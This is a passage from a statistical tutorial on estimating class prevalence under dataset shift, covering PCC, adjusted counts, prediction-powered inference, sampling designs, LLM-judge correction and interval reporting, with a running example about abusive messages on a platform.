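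A change to Perspective in May 2022 happened to give Wu and Resnick some evidence about which assumption was better. The new version gave many comments much lower scores. They calibrated the old and new versions separately, using the same labelled comments. The label-shift estimates still dropped sharply at the changeover, whereas the calibrated PCC estimates stayed at about the same level. A sudden and lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms in the same week is unlikely, so the drop is evidence against the label-shift estimates.

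They recommend that researchers on other projects run a similar check by applying both methods to two independent classifiers and preferring the method whose two estimates agree. Suppose the staff have a second, stronger classifier, also calibrated on last year's messages, with an a − b of 0.6. The table shows what the staff would find in two cases.

| True change | PCC, first classifier | PCC, stronger classifier | PACC, first classifier | PACC, stronger classifier |
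|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift from 27% to 50% | 34% | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| Covariate shift from 27% to 34%, with stable shares at each score | 34% | 34% | 50% | 39% |

The check works best when the classifiers differ in strength. Two equally weak classifiers would keep PCC close to last year's prevalence, so their PCC estimates would agree even if both were badly wrong. For the same reason, the fact that PCC's estimates stayed smooth through Perspective's changeover is weaker evidence for PCC than the sharp drop is against label shift. Two classifiers can also agree because both miss the same thing, such as a new slang term.

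### Product reviews under four kinds of shift

González and colleagues point out that almost all earlier experiments on quantification tested only label shift, so they used Amazon reviews of books and electronics to create several kinds of change. Except in the test of concept shift, they counted one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and dropped those with three stars. Each classifier was a logistic regression trained on the words of 5,000 reviews. At each setting they drew 50 test samples, usually of 500 reviews each, and they repeated everything with ten training sets.

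In the label shift experiments, the positive share ranged from 2% to 98% in training and from 0% to 100% in the test samples. The table gives average errors in percentage points for each stated difference between test and training prevalence. Differences in the opposite direction gave similar results. DyS is a distribution-matching method.

| Change in prevalence | CC | ACC | PCC | PACC | DyS | EM |
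|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 points | 9.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 points | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 80 points | 35.5 | 8.1 | 35.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

PCC and CC failed as expected when the shift was large. ACC's errors were usually much smaller than its average error, but it occasionally made huge errors when 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the denominator of the correction was below 0.05.

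PCC was off by 11 points even with no shift, where calibrated scores should do best, probably because its scores were miscalibrated. González and colleagues tuned each method on artificial samples with many different prevalences, and the tuning options included giving both classes equal weight in training. When the training data are very uneven, equal weighting moves the average score away from the true prevalence. When they varied the mix of books and electronics instead, the training sets were between 25% and 75% positive, and PCC was off by only about one point if neither the mix nor the prevalence changed. The table therefore shows PCC at its worst for small shifts, though not for large ones.

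To test what they call global covariate shift, they changed the mix of book and electronics reviews. They kept the prevalence the same in one set of tests and changed it as well in another. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, of classifiers trained on half positive and half negative reviews. A partial change means the share of books was 50 percentage points lower in the test sample than in training.

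| Products, training to test | Test prevalence | CC | PCC | PACC | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Partial change | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Books to electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Electronics to books | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Same mix | 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Partial change | 75% | 7.3 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Books to electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
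| Electronics to books | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

When the prevalence stayed at 50%, PCC had the smallest error in every row. The other methods adjusted their estimates for the new products' unfamiliar scores as if the prevalence had changed. A method that always estimated 50% would have had no error in these tests, so they show only that PCC is less affected by new kinds of text than the other methods are. They don't show whether it can track a change in prevalence.

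The tests at 75% don't show whether it can either. González and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, but they raised the share of positive reviews within both product categories, which makes an ambiguous review more likely to be positive and so changes the true posterior. These tests are closer to a label shift combined with a change of products. EM did best overall when the mix changed only moderately. But when the products changed from electronics to books, it was the worst of the four methods, all of which were off by at least 19 points.

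The test of local covariate shift varied the number of positive book reviews and kept the proportions of all other reviews fixed. The classifier trained on 2,500 book reviews, two thirds of them positive, and 2,500 electronics reviews, one third of them positive. The overall prevalence in the test samples ranged from 25%, with no positive book reviews, to 75%. The adjusted methods did worse than under an ordinary label shift of the same size because the mix of positive reviews changed. For example, when the prevalence was low, a larger share of them were about electronics.

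CC and PCC unexpectedly did better than under ordinary label shift. Both tend to overestimate when the prevalence falls, but most of the remaining positives were electronics reviews, which the classifier missed more often, and this cancelled part of the overestimate. When the prevalence rose, the extra positives were book reviews, which the classifier recognised more easily, so the usual underestimate was smaller too. González and colleagues call this serendipitous. If the classifier had recognised positive electronics reviews better than positive book reviews, the same shift would have made the errors larger.

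To create concept shift, González and colleagues used equal numbers of reviews with each star rating and changed how many stars counted as positive. In the most extreme case, a review needed at least two stars to count as positive in the training set but five in the test set. Prevalence therefore fell from 80% to 20%, even though both sets had the same mix of reviews. A method that was perfect by the training standard would estimate 80%, which is 60 points too high. The errors of CC and PCC can partly cancel here too, but only by luck. They conclude that no existing method is robust to all of these shifts.

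### Three collections of reviews and three language models

Moreo tested covariate shift on reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. IMDb has long film reviews by ordinary users, Rotten Tomatoes has short ones by critics, and Yelp has reviews of businesses. Moreo used the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to train classifiers on one collection, the source, and tested them on reviews drawn from the source and a second collection, the target. Each of the six source-target pairings had 100 test sets of 250 reviews, which changed gradually from all source reviews to all target reviews.

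The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for some of the 18 combinations of pairing and model. The label-shift methods are PACC, EM and KDEy. The last column gives the errors from averaging the scores after TransCal sets their temperature using weighted source data.

| Source to target | Model | PCC | Label-shift methods, best to worst | TransCal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb to Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 3.6 | 5.1 to 5.6 | 2.4 |
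| IMDb to Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 7.3 | 13.0 to 16.0 | 3.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes to Yelp | DistilBERT | 6.4 | 11.2 to 13.1 | 3.4 |
| Yelp to IMDb | RoBERTa | 3.7 | 5.3 to 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 2.3 | 1.9 to 4.2 | 2.0 |

PCC usually beat the label-shift methods by a wide margin, and even CC beat them in most cases. The TransCal average did best, beating PCC and all three label-shift methods at once in 63% of the 1,800 test sets. It was also the least affected by how many reviews came from the new collection.

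However, half of the reviews in each of the three collections are positive, so the prevalence hardly changed here either. The true share in a random set of 250 reviews differs from 50% by about 2.5 points on average. Always answering 50% would therefore have beaten PCC in most rows of the table and roughly matched the TransCal average.

This may explain much of TransCal's success, because a high temperature moves every score towards 0.5 and so moves the average towards 50%, which happens to be the correct prevalence for these collections. Moreo suggests another, compatible explanation, which is that TransCal's scores may be better calibrated over a whole dataset than at each individual score, since TransCal did less well in a separate test of calibration error.

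For label shift, Moreo used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, and drew test sets with prevalences spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The ranking of methods almost reversed. KDEy had the best average rank of the 13 methods at 4.1, followed by PACC at 4.5 and two versions of EM at 4.6 and 4.9. CC averaged 9.0, and the TransCal average came last at 9.7. This test didn't include PCC.

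The TransCal average was off by around 20 percentage points on most of these datasets. Always guessing 50% would be off by 25 points on average, so these errors are also consistent with TransCal mostly pulling estimates towards the middle.

One method, DoC ("difference of confidence"), did fairly well under both kinds of shift. It predicts a classifier's accuracy from changes in its average confidence, and Moreo converted these predictions into prevalence estimates. However, DoC learns from sample datasets meant to resemble the expected shift. Moreo gave it samples with varied class proportions for the label-shift tests and ordinary random samples for the others, so it also had some information about which shift to expect. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure of the type of shift before choosing a method.

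Together, the review experiments are strong evidence that an adjusted count can wrongly show a change in prevalence when the kind of text changes. They provide much less evidence about how well PCC tracks a real change in prevalence caused by covariate shift. That evidence comes from other studies. In Wu and Resnick's simulation, prevalence rose from 23% to 60%, and calibrated PCC from the strong classifier captured nearly all of the rise. In Kim and colleagues' mortality surveys, the random forest's estimate also came close to the target's much lower death rate.

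### When both the mix and the proportions change

When an election and a feud happen in the same month, neither assumption holds for the whole platform, but sometimes one still holds within each part of the platform. González and colleagues note that their local shift would reduce to label shift if the hidden subgroups were visible.

Suppose half of last year's messages came from a gaming forum, where 40% were abusive, and half from a cooking forum, where 10% were. This month the gaming forum supplies 80% of the messages, and a feud there has raised its share of abuse to 60%. Nothing has changed in the cooking forum. The true prevalence is

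0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

Suppose the scores were calibrated within each forum last year. In the gaming forum, the average score was 0.58 for abusive messages and 0.28 for civil ones. In the cooking forum, the averages were 0.37 and 0.07. If these averages stay the same, the average score across all messages this month is 0.46 in the gaming forum and 0.10 in the cooking forum.

PCC for the whole platform is 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 39%. It accounts for the growth of the gaming forum but misses most of the effect of the feud. PACC for the whole platform uses last year's overall averages, 0.538 for abusive messages and 0.154 for civil ones. It gives (0.388 − 0.154) / 0.384, or 61%, because it also attributes the growth of the gaming forum to label shift. Applying PACC to each forum separately gives the right answer:

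gaming: (0.46 − 0.28) / 0.30 = 60%

cooking: (0.10 − 0.07) / 0.30 = 10%

Weighting these by the forums' current sizes gives 50%.

The correction needs enough labelled messages of both classes in every group. Of 500 labelled messages from last year, only about 25 would be abusive messages from the cooking forum, so their average score would be a rough estimate. If the platform were split into dozens of forums, some of the denominators would be almost entirely noise. Label shift also has to hold within each group. If the feud involves only one clan in the gaming forum, and its insults are easier or harder to recognise than other abuse there, label shift fails within that forum too.

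### A decision procedure

The staff can work through the following steps before they publish an estimate.

1. Check whether the meaning of the label has changed. New rules, new annotators or a different annotation screen can all cause concept shift, which the staff can correct only with new labels.

2. Ask how the labels arise. If readers judge the finished text, start with PCC. If the label is a fact that shaped the text, such as who wrote it, start with PACC, or with EM if the scores are well calibrated on the source. The staff's labels are readers' judgements, so PCC is the natural starting point for them.

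3. Check what the chosen method needs. For PCC, this means that the source covers the target's inputs and that the scores are right on average within the groups whose sizes are likely to change. For PACC, it means that a − b is well above zero and that there are enough labelled examples of both classes to measure it.

4. Compute both estimates. If they are 34% and 35%, and the decision at hand would be the same for either, the choice between them matters little. A small gap doesn't rule out concept shift or poor coverage, though, since both methods can be wrong together.

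5. If the gap is large, test whether the score histogram and other features fit a label shift. If they don't, drop the adjusted count for the whole collection. If they do, both estimates remain possible, and a second classifier of different strength can help to separate them. Labels from two earlier periods can help too, by showing whether the shares at each score or the class histograms were more stable in the past.

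6. If both the mix and the class proportions have probably changed, divide the collection into a few groups within which one assumption is plausible. Estimate each group separately, using PCC in some and PACC in others if necessary, and weight the results by the groups' current sizes.

7. If the estimates still disagree, publish both and name the assumption behind each. In the running example, that means reporting 34% if each score still means what it did last year and 50% if only the proportions of abusive and civil messages have changed. Averaging them to get 42% would be a mistake, because neither assumption supports that figure. If the difference matters, the next step is to label some of this month's messages.

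## Checking and repairing the estimate with labels from the target

Last year's labels and this month's scores gave the staff two estimates, 34% and 50%. Suppose they now pick 400 of this month's 100,000 messages at random and read them. If messages with a given score are still abusive as often as they were last year, about 137 of the 400 should be abusive. If only the class proportions have changed, about 200 should be. The standard error of the count is about 10 messages, so the sample will almost certainly distinguish between the two estimates. If new rules had moved the prevalence to 10% or 80%, the sample would show that too.

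The staff can use the same labels to measure the mean bias of the scores. They subtract each message's label from its score and average the differences, as they did with last year's data. Because these messages come from the target, the result needs no assumption about what has changed and holds under label shift, covariate shift and concept shift. It also holds for kinds of message that didn't exist last year, because a random sample contains them in roughly the right proportion, so the staff no longer need worst-case bounds for them.

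The sample has to be random, and the readers have to use the same definition of abuse as the estimate. Messages that users have reported would not be a suitable sample, because people report some kinds of abuse far more readily than others.

### The difference estimator

Once the staff have measured the bias, they can subtract it:

estimate = average score of all N items + average of (label − score) over the n labelled items

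*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the correction a "rectifier". *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, PPI is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. The 2023 paper also acknowledges this, and extends the idea to medians and regression coefficients.

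The proof that it is unbiased takes three lines. Let S be the average score in the whole collection and P the prevalence there. Averaging over all the samples the staff could have drawn,

E[estimate] = S + E[average of (label − score) over the sample]

= S + (P − S), **because the sample is random**

= P

The average score cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are miscalibrated, out of date or nonsense. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds at every sample size. However, the scores must not depend on the new labels, or the correction will be too small. If the staff also want to train on the 400 messages, they can score them by cross-validation.

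### What 400 labels are worth

In the original running example, the scores are calibrated and their average is 27%. Suppose 112 of the 400 labelled messages (28%) are abusive, and the average score of those 400 is 28.5%. Then:

estimate = 27% + (28% − 28.5%) = 26.5%

The estimate is lower than the share in the sample because the sample happened to include slightly too many high-scoring messages. The staff can see this because they know the scores of all 100,000 messages.

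With labels alone, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points. The difference estimator replaces the variance of the labels with the variance of label minus score, which for calibrated scores is the expected Brier score:

√(0.135 / 400) = 1.8 points

Without the scores, the staff would have to label about 580 messages to get an equally good estimate. Using the scores therefore reduces their reading by about 180 messages, which is useful but modest.

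The saving in labels depends on a − b, the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives. For calibrated scores, this gap is the share of the labels' variance that the scores explain, so n labels combined with the scores give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − (a − b)) labels alone. The table shows this equivalent number for 400 labels at a prevalence of 27%.

| a − b | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels alone |
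|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant score) | 2.2 points | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 points | 444 |
| 0.315 (running example) | 1.8 points | 584 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 points | 4,000 |

Scores can reduce the number of labels needed even when PCC itself is badly wrong. During the feud, PCC is 16 points too low, but messages with higher scores are still more often abusive. The difference estimator corrects the 16 points and has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for labels alone. This is also a better use of labels than the one Card and Smith tested, in which the whole classifier was trained on the new sample and PCC did worse than the sample's plain share of positives.

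### When scores add nothing

A constant score adds nothing because it cancels out. According to Mozer, poor predictions leave the estimator no more precise than the sample's share of positives. Overconfident predictions can make it less precise. Suppose half of the messages score 0.9 and 60% of them are abusive, while the other half score 0.1 and 40% of them are abusive. With 400 labels, the difference estimator has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the labels alone.

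The remedy is to give the scores less weight:

estimate = share of positives in the sample + λ × (average score of all items − average score in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the scores. When the collection is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the slope of a regression of the labels on the scores. For calibrated scores the slope is 1. In the overconfident example it is 0.25, because the share of abusive messages rises by 0.2 when the score rises by 0.8. Using this λ lowers the standard error to just under 2.5 points. Recent papers call this version PPI++, and Mozer equates it with the generalized regression estimator from survey statistics. Estimating λ from the same labels adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

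Another option is to refit the calibration map on the new labels and average the new scores. With binning, or with Platt scaling on unsoftened labels, the differences between labels and new scores sum to zero on the labeled sample, so the correction is zero and the recalibrated PCC equals the corrected estimate. For maps without this property, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a formula that recalibrates first and then adds the remaining average difference.

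A single correction for the whole collection can't fix comparisons between its parts. If the scores are five points too low in the gaming forum and five points too high in the cooking forum, the estimated difference between the two stays ten points off. Mozer shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce this kind of bias. The staff would need a separate correction for each forum, and with 200 labels in each, the estimated difference would have a standard error of nearly four points.

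### Where to spend the labels

A simple random sample is the safest design but not always the most efficient. The staff can divide the collection into strata (non-overlapping groups), draw a random sample from each, and weight each stratum's average correction by its share of the collection:

estimate = average score + sum over strata of (stratum's share × average of (label − score) in it)

The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's share times the standard deviation of label minus score within it. In the running example, this means about 200 labels at a score of 0.1, 165 at 0.4 and 35 at 0.9. The stratum at 0.4 gets more than its share because its labels are the hardest to predict. But the standard error only falls from 1.84 to 1.79 points, so this split isn't worth the staff's effort when the class is common and the scores are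 calibrated.

Strata based on coverage can help more. In the livestream example, 40% of this month's messages come from livestreams, and their scores are 0.4 too high on average. If the other scores are calibrated and as informative as in the running example, a simple random sample of 400 messages gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Fixing the number of livestream messages in the sample at 160 reduces this to 2.1 points, because that number no longer varies by chance. Raising it to the optimal 190 barely changes the standard error.

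If the staff were confident that nothing had changed outside livestreams, they could use all 400 labels on livestream messages and rely on PCC for the rest. The livestream share would then contribute only one point to the standard error. This would be risky, because the new labels could not reveal an error in the estimate for the other 60% of messages.

The staff can also give every message its own probability π of selection. In that case they divide each labelled message's difference by its π:

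estimate = average score + (1/N) × sum over labelled items of (label − score) / π

A message with a selection probability π of 0.01 enters one sample in a hundred on average and is given a weight of 100 when it does, so it counts once on average. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives this weighted form for national statistics, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives one for opinion surveys. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the staff know every π and none is zero. If they read only high-scoring messages, the other messages have a π of zero, and no weighting can make up for leaving them out.

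### Rare classes

Suppose again that 100 of the 100,000 messages contain a credible threat. A random sample of 400 will probably contain none, but the staff could not then report that there were no threats, because that result is consistent with a prevalence of up to about 0.75%, or 750 threats. The usual formula for the interval is also unreliable with so few positives.

Sampling by score helps, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring messages contain 80 of the 100 threats, and the staff label 200 of these messages and 200 of the other 99,000. The first group contributes a standard error of about 17 threats, and the second about 99. Each label in the second group represents 495 messages, so finding a single threat there would add 495 to the estimated total. A simple random sample of 400 messages would have a standard error of 158. To reduce the standard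 error to 14 when sampling by score, the staff would have to label all 1,000 high-scoring messages and 9,000 of the others.

Few organisations can afford that many human labels every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model instead. The company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, typically with a budget of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items eligible. The risk score affects only which items are sampled, and weights correct the estimate for this. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times more common in these samples than in samples drawn by views alone.

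Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them in violation, with 10,000 labels. Using the risk score narrowed the intervals by 46%. Squaring the score narrowed them by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with huge weights dominated the estimate. When they made the score much less informative, the intervals widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the prevalence. With this design, a deteriorating classifier makes the estimate less precise, whereas with PCC it can bias the estimate.

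Using a language model to label the items brings back the problem of false positives. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable items, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, about half of it from false positives. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and suggest correcting the estimate once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate both error rates from human labels on items drawn by the same sampling design. This requires many labels, because even with 4,000 human-labelled acceptable items, the estimate of a 0.1% false positive rate would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the rate itself.

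### Correcting a language model's judgments

Researchers often have one language model judge another's answers, then report the share it marks correct. This is CC with the judging model as the classifier, and it has the same bias. In 2026, several papers compared two corrections, PPI and the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The latter, which two epidemiologists published in 1978, is the same as the adjusted count (ACC).

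Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the human-labelled items are a random subset of the collection. To see how much this can matter, suppose a language model labels 70% of abusive messages and 10% of civil ones abusive. The prevalence is 27%, the collection is very large, and the staff have labelled 400 random messages from it. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these standard errors:

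| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen (ACC) | 2.9 points |
| PPI | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.61) | 1.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the language model and estimating prevalence from the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the two error rates, so it discards the direct evidence about prevalence in a random sample. Its advantage is that its labels needn't come from the target, provided the error rates are the same there.

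*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when a judge's error rates differ between the models it evaluates. It measures the judge's quality by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is the denominator of the adjusted count. In one simulation, the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model's answers and up to 0.6 on another's. When the gap was largest, applying one set of error rates to both models gave a worse estimate of their difference in accuracy than the uncorrected judgments did. PPI++ stayed fairly accurate because it used human labels for each model.

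Gaps of this size occur in practice. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. Fiedler reports a case in which the correction led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model, and recommends publishing J for each model along with the estimate. The messaging platform's staff would take the same risk if they corrected this month's labels with last year's error rates.

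No correction based on error rates can recover positives from a judge that never flags any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions. In one of its tests, the judge flagged no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured prevalence is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can't be above zero. PPI avoids this problem because, if every score is zero, it returns the share of positives in the human-labelled random sample.

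### Intervals that include the calibration error

A 95% interval should contain the true prevalence in 95% of repetitions. For 100,000 messages in the running example, the spread formula for PCC gives an interval of only ±0.23 points, because it treats the scores as exactly right. If the staff fitted the calibration map to 500 messages, the map alone has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the interval should be about 14 times as wide, even if nothing has changed since last year.

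The bootstrap can include this uncertainty:

1. Draw 500 messages with replacement from the 500 calibration messages, and refit the map.
2. If the scored messages are themselves a sample from a larger collection, resample them too.
3. Apply the new map and average the scores.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

If several messages come from the same thread, the staff should draw whole threads instead, because such messages don't provide independent evidence.

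Leaving out the first step also makes a large difference in methods for label shift. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated estimates from 100 labelled and 500 unlabelled items. Intervals meant to contain the true prevalence 90% of the time did so only 64% to 75% of the time when they were calculated without the uncertainty from the labelled items. Bootstrapping both sets raised this to between 91% and 95%, but widened the intervals from about 8 points to between 12 and 17.

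Alejandro Moreo and Nicola Salvati tested three label-shift methods on 26 real two-class datasets in the *Proceedings of the 5th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2025). Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence 71% of the time when they resampled only the target and 87% of the time when they resampled only the labelled data. Resampling both was no better than resampling the labelled data alone. They attribute the shortfall to uncertainty from the shift itself, which the ordinary bootstrap doesn't reproduce. They also found that one can train the classifier once and resample only its outputs, which cut training time by about 97%.

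Biased scores can make intervals both wider and less reliable. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, added a constant to the log-odds of every score, which made all the scores too high but kept their order. They then checked how often 90% intervals from various label-shift methods contained the true prevalence. As the bias grew, methods that sort scores into bins of equal width had larger errors and wider intervals, yet those intervals contained the true prevalence less often. At the largest bias, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.94. With eight equal bins, nearly every item falls in the top bin, so the histogram can hardly distinguish the classes.

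Bins with equal numbers of labelled items avoided the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Intervals for the adjusted count became much wider under extreme bias but still contained the true value often enough. Igiraneza and colleagues did not test plain PCC, but it would do far worse because the bias would directly shift its average.

All of these intervals also depend on an assumption about the shift. The difference estimator doesn't require such an assumption, and with 400 random labels from the month of the feud, its interval would be about 50% ± 4 points.

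### What to report

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of a study that states its method. It used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives this correction:

estimate = (share labelled similar − 0.032) / 0.840

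For the intervals, the study resampled whole papers and also varied the two error rates 10,000 times. According to the study, none of the labelled pairs consisted of two human comments, and the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs is plausible but untested. If the model labelled 5% of a group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.1%, but the uncertainty from those 94 dissimilar pairs alone would give it a standard error of about 2.1 points.

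A report of a prevalence estimate should state:

- which collection it describes, over what period, and whether it counts items or views
- the definition of the positive class, and who applied it
- the exact classifier or language model, including its version and any prompt
- how many labelled items went into the calibration map or error rates, where they came from, and how many were positive
- the method, and what it assumes has stayed the same since those labels were made
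- how many target items people labelled, how they chose them, and the weights if the chances of selection were unequal
- the estimate before and after correction
- the interval, and which sources of error it leaves out

For the running example, the staff could write: "We estimate that 26.5% of the 100,000 messages sent in May were abusive under our current rules (95% interval: 22.9% to 30.1%). Our moderators labelled 400 messages drawn at random from that month. The classifier's average score was 27.0%, and the labels lowered the estimate by 0.5 percentage points. The interval reflects the size of the labelled sample but not disagreement between moderators."
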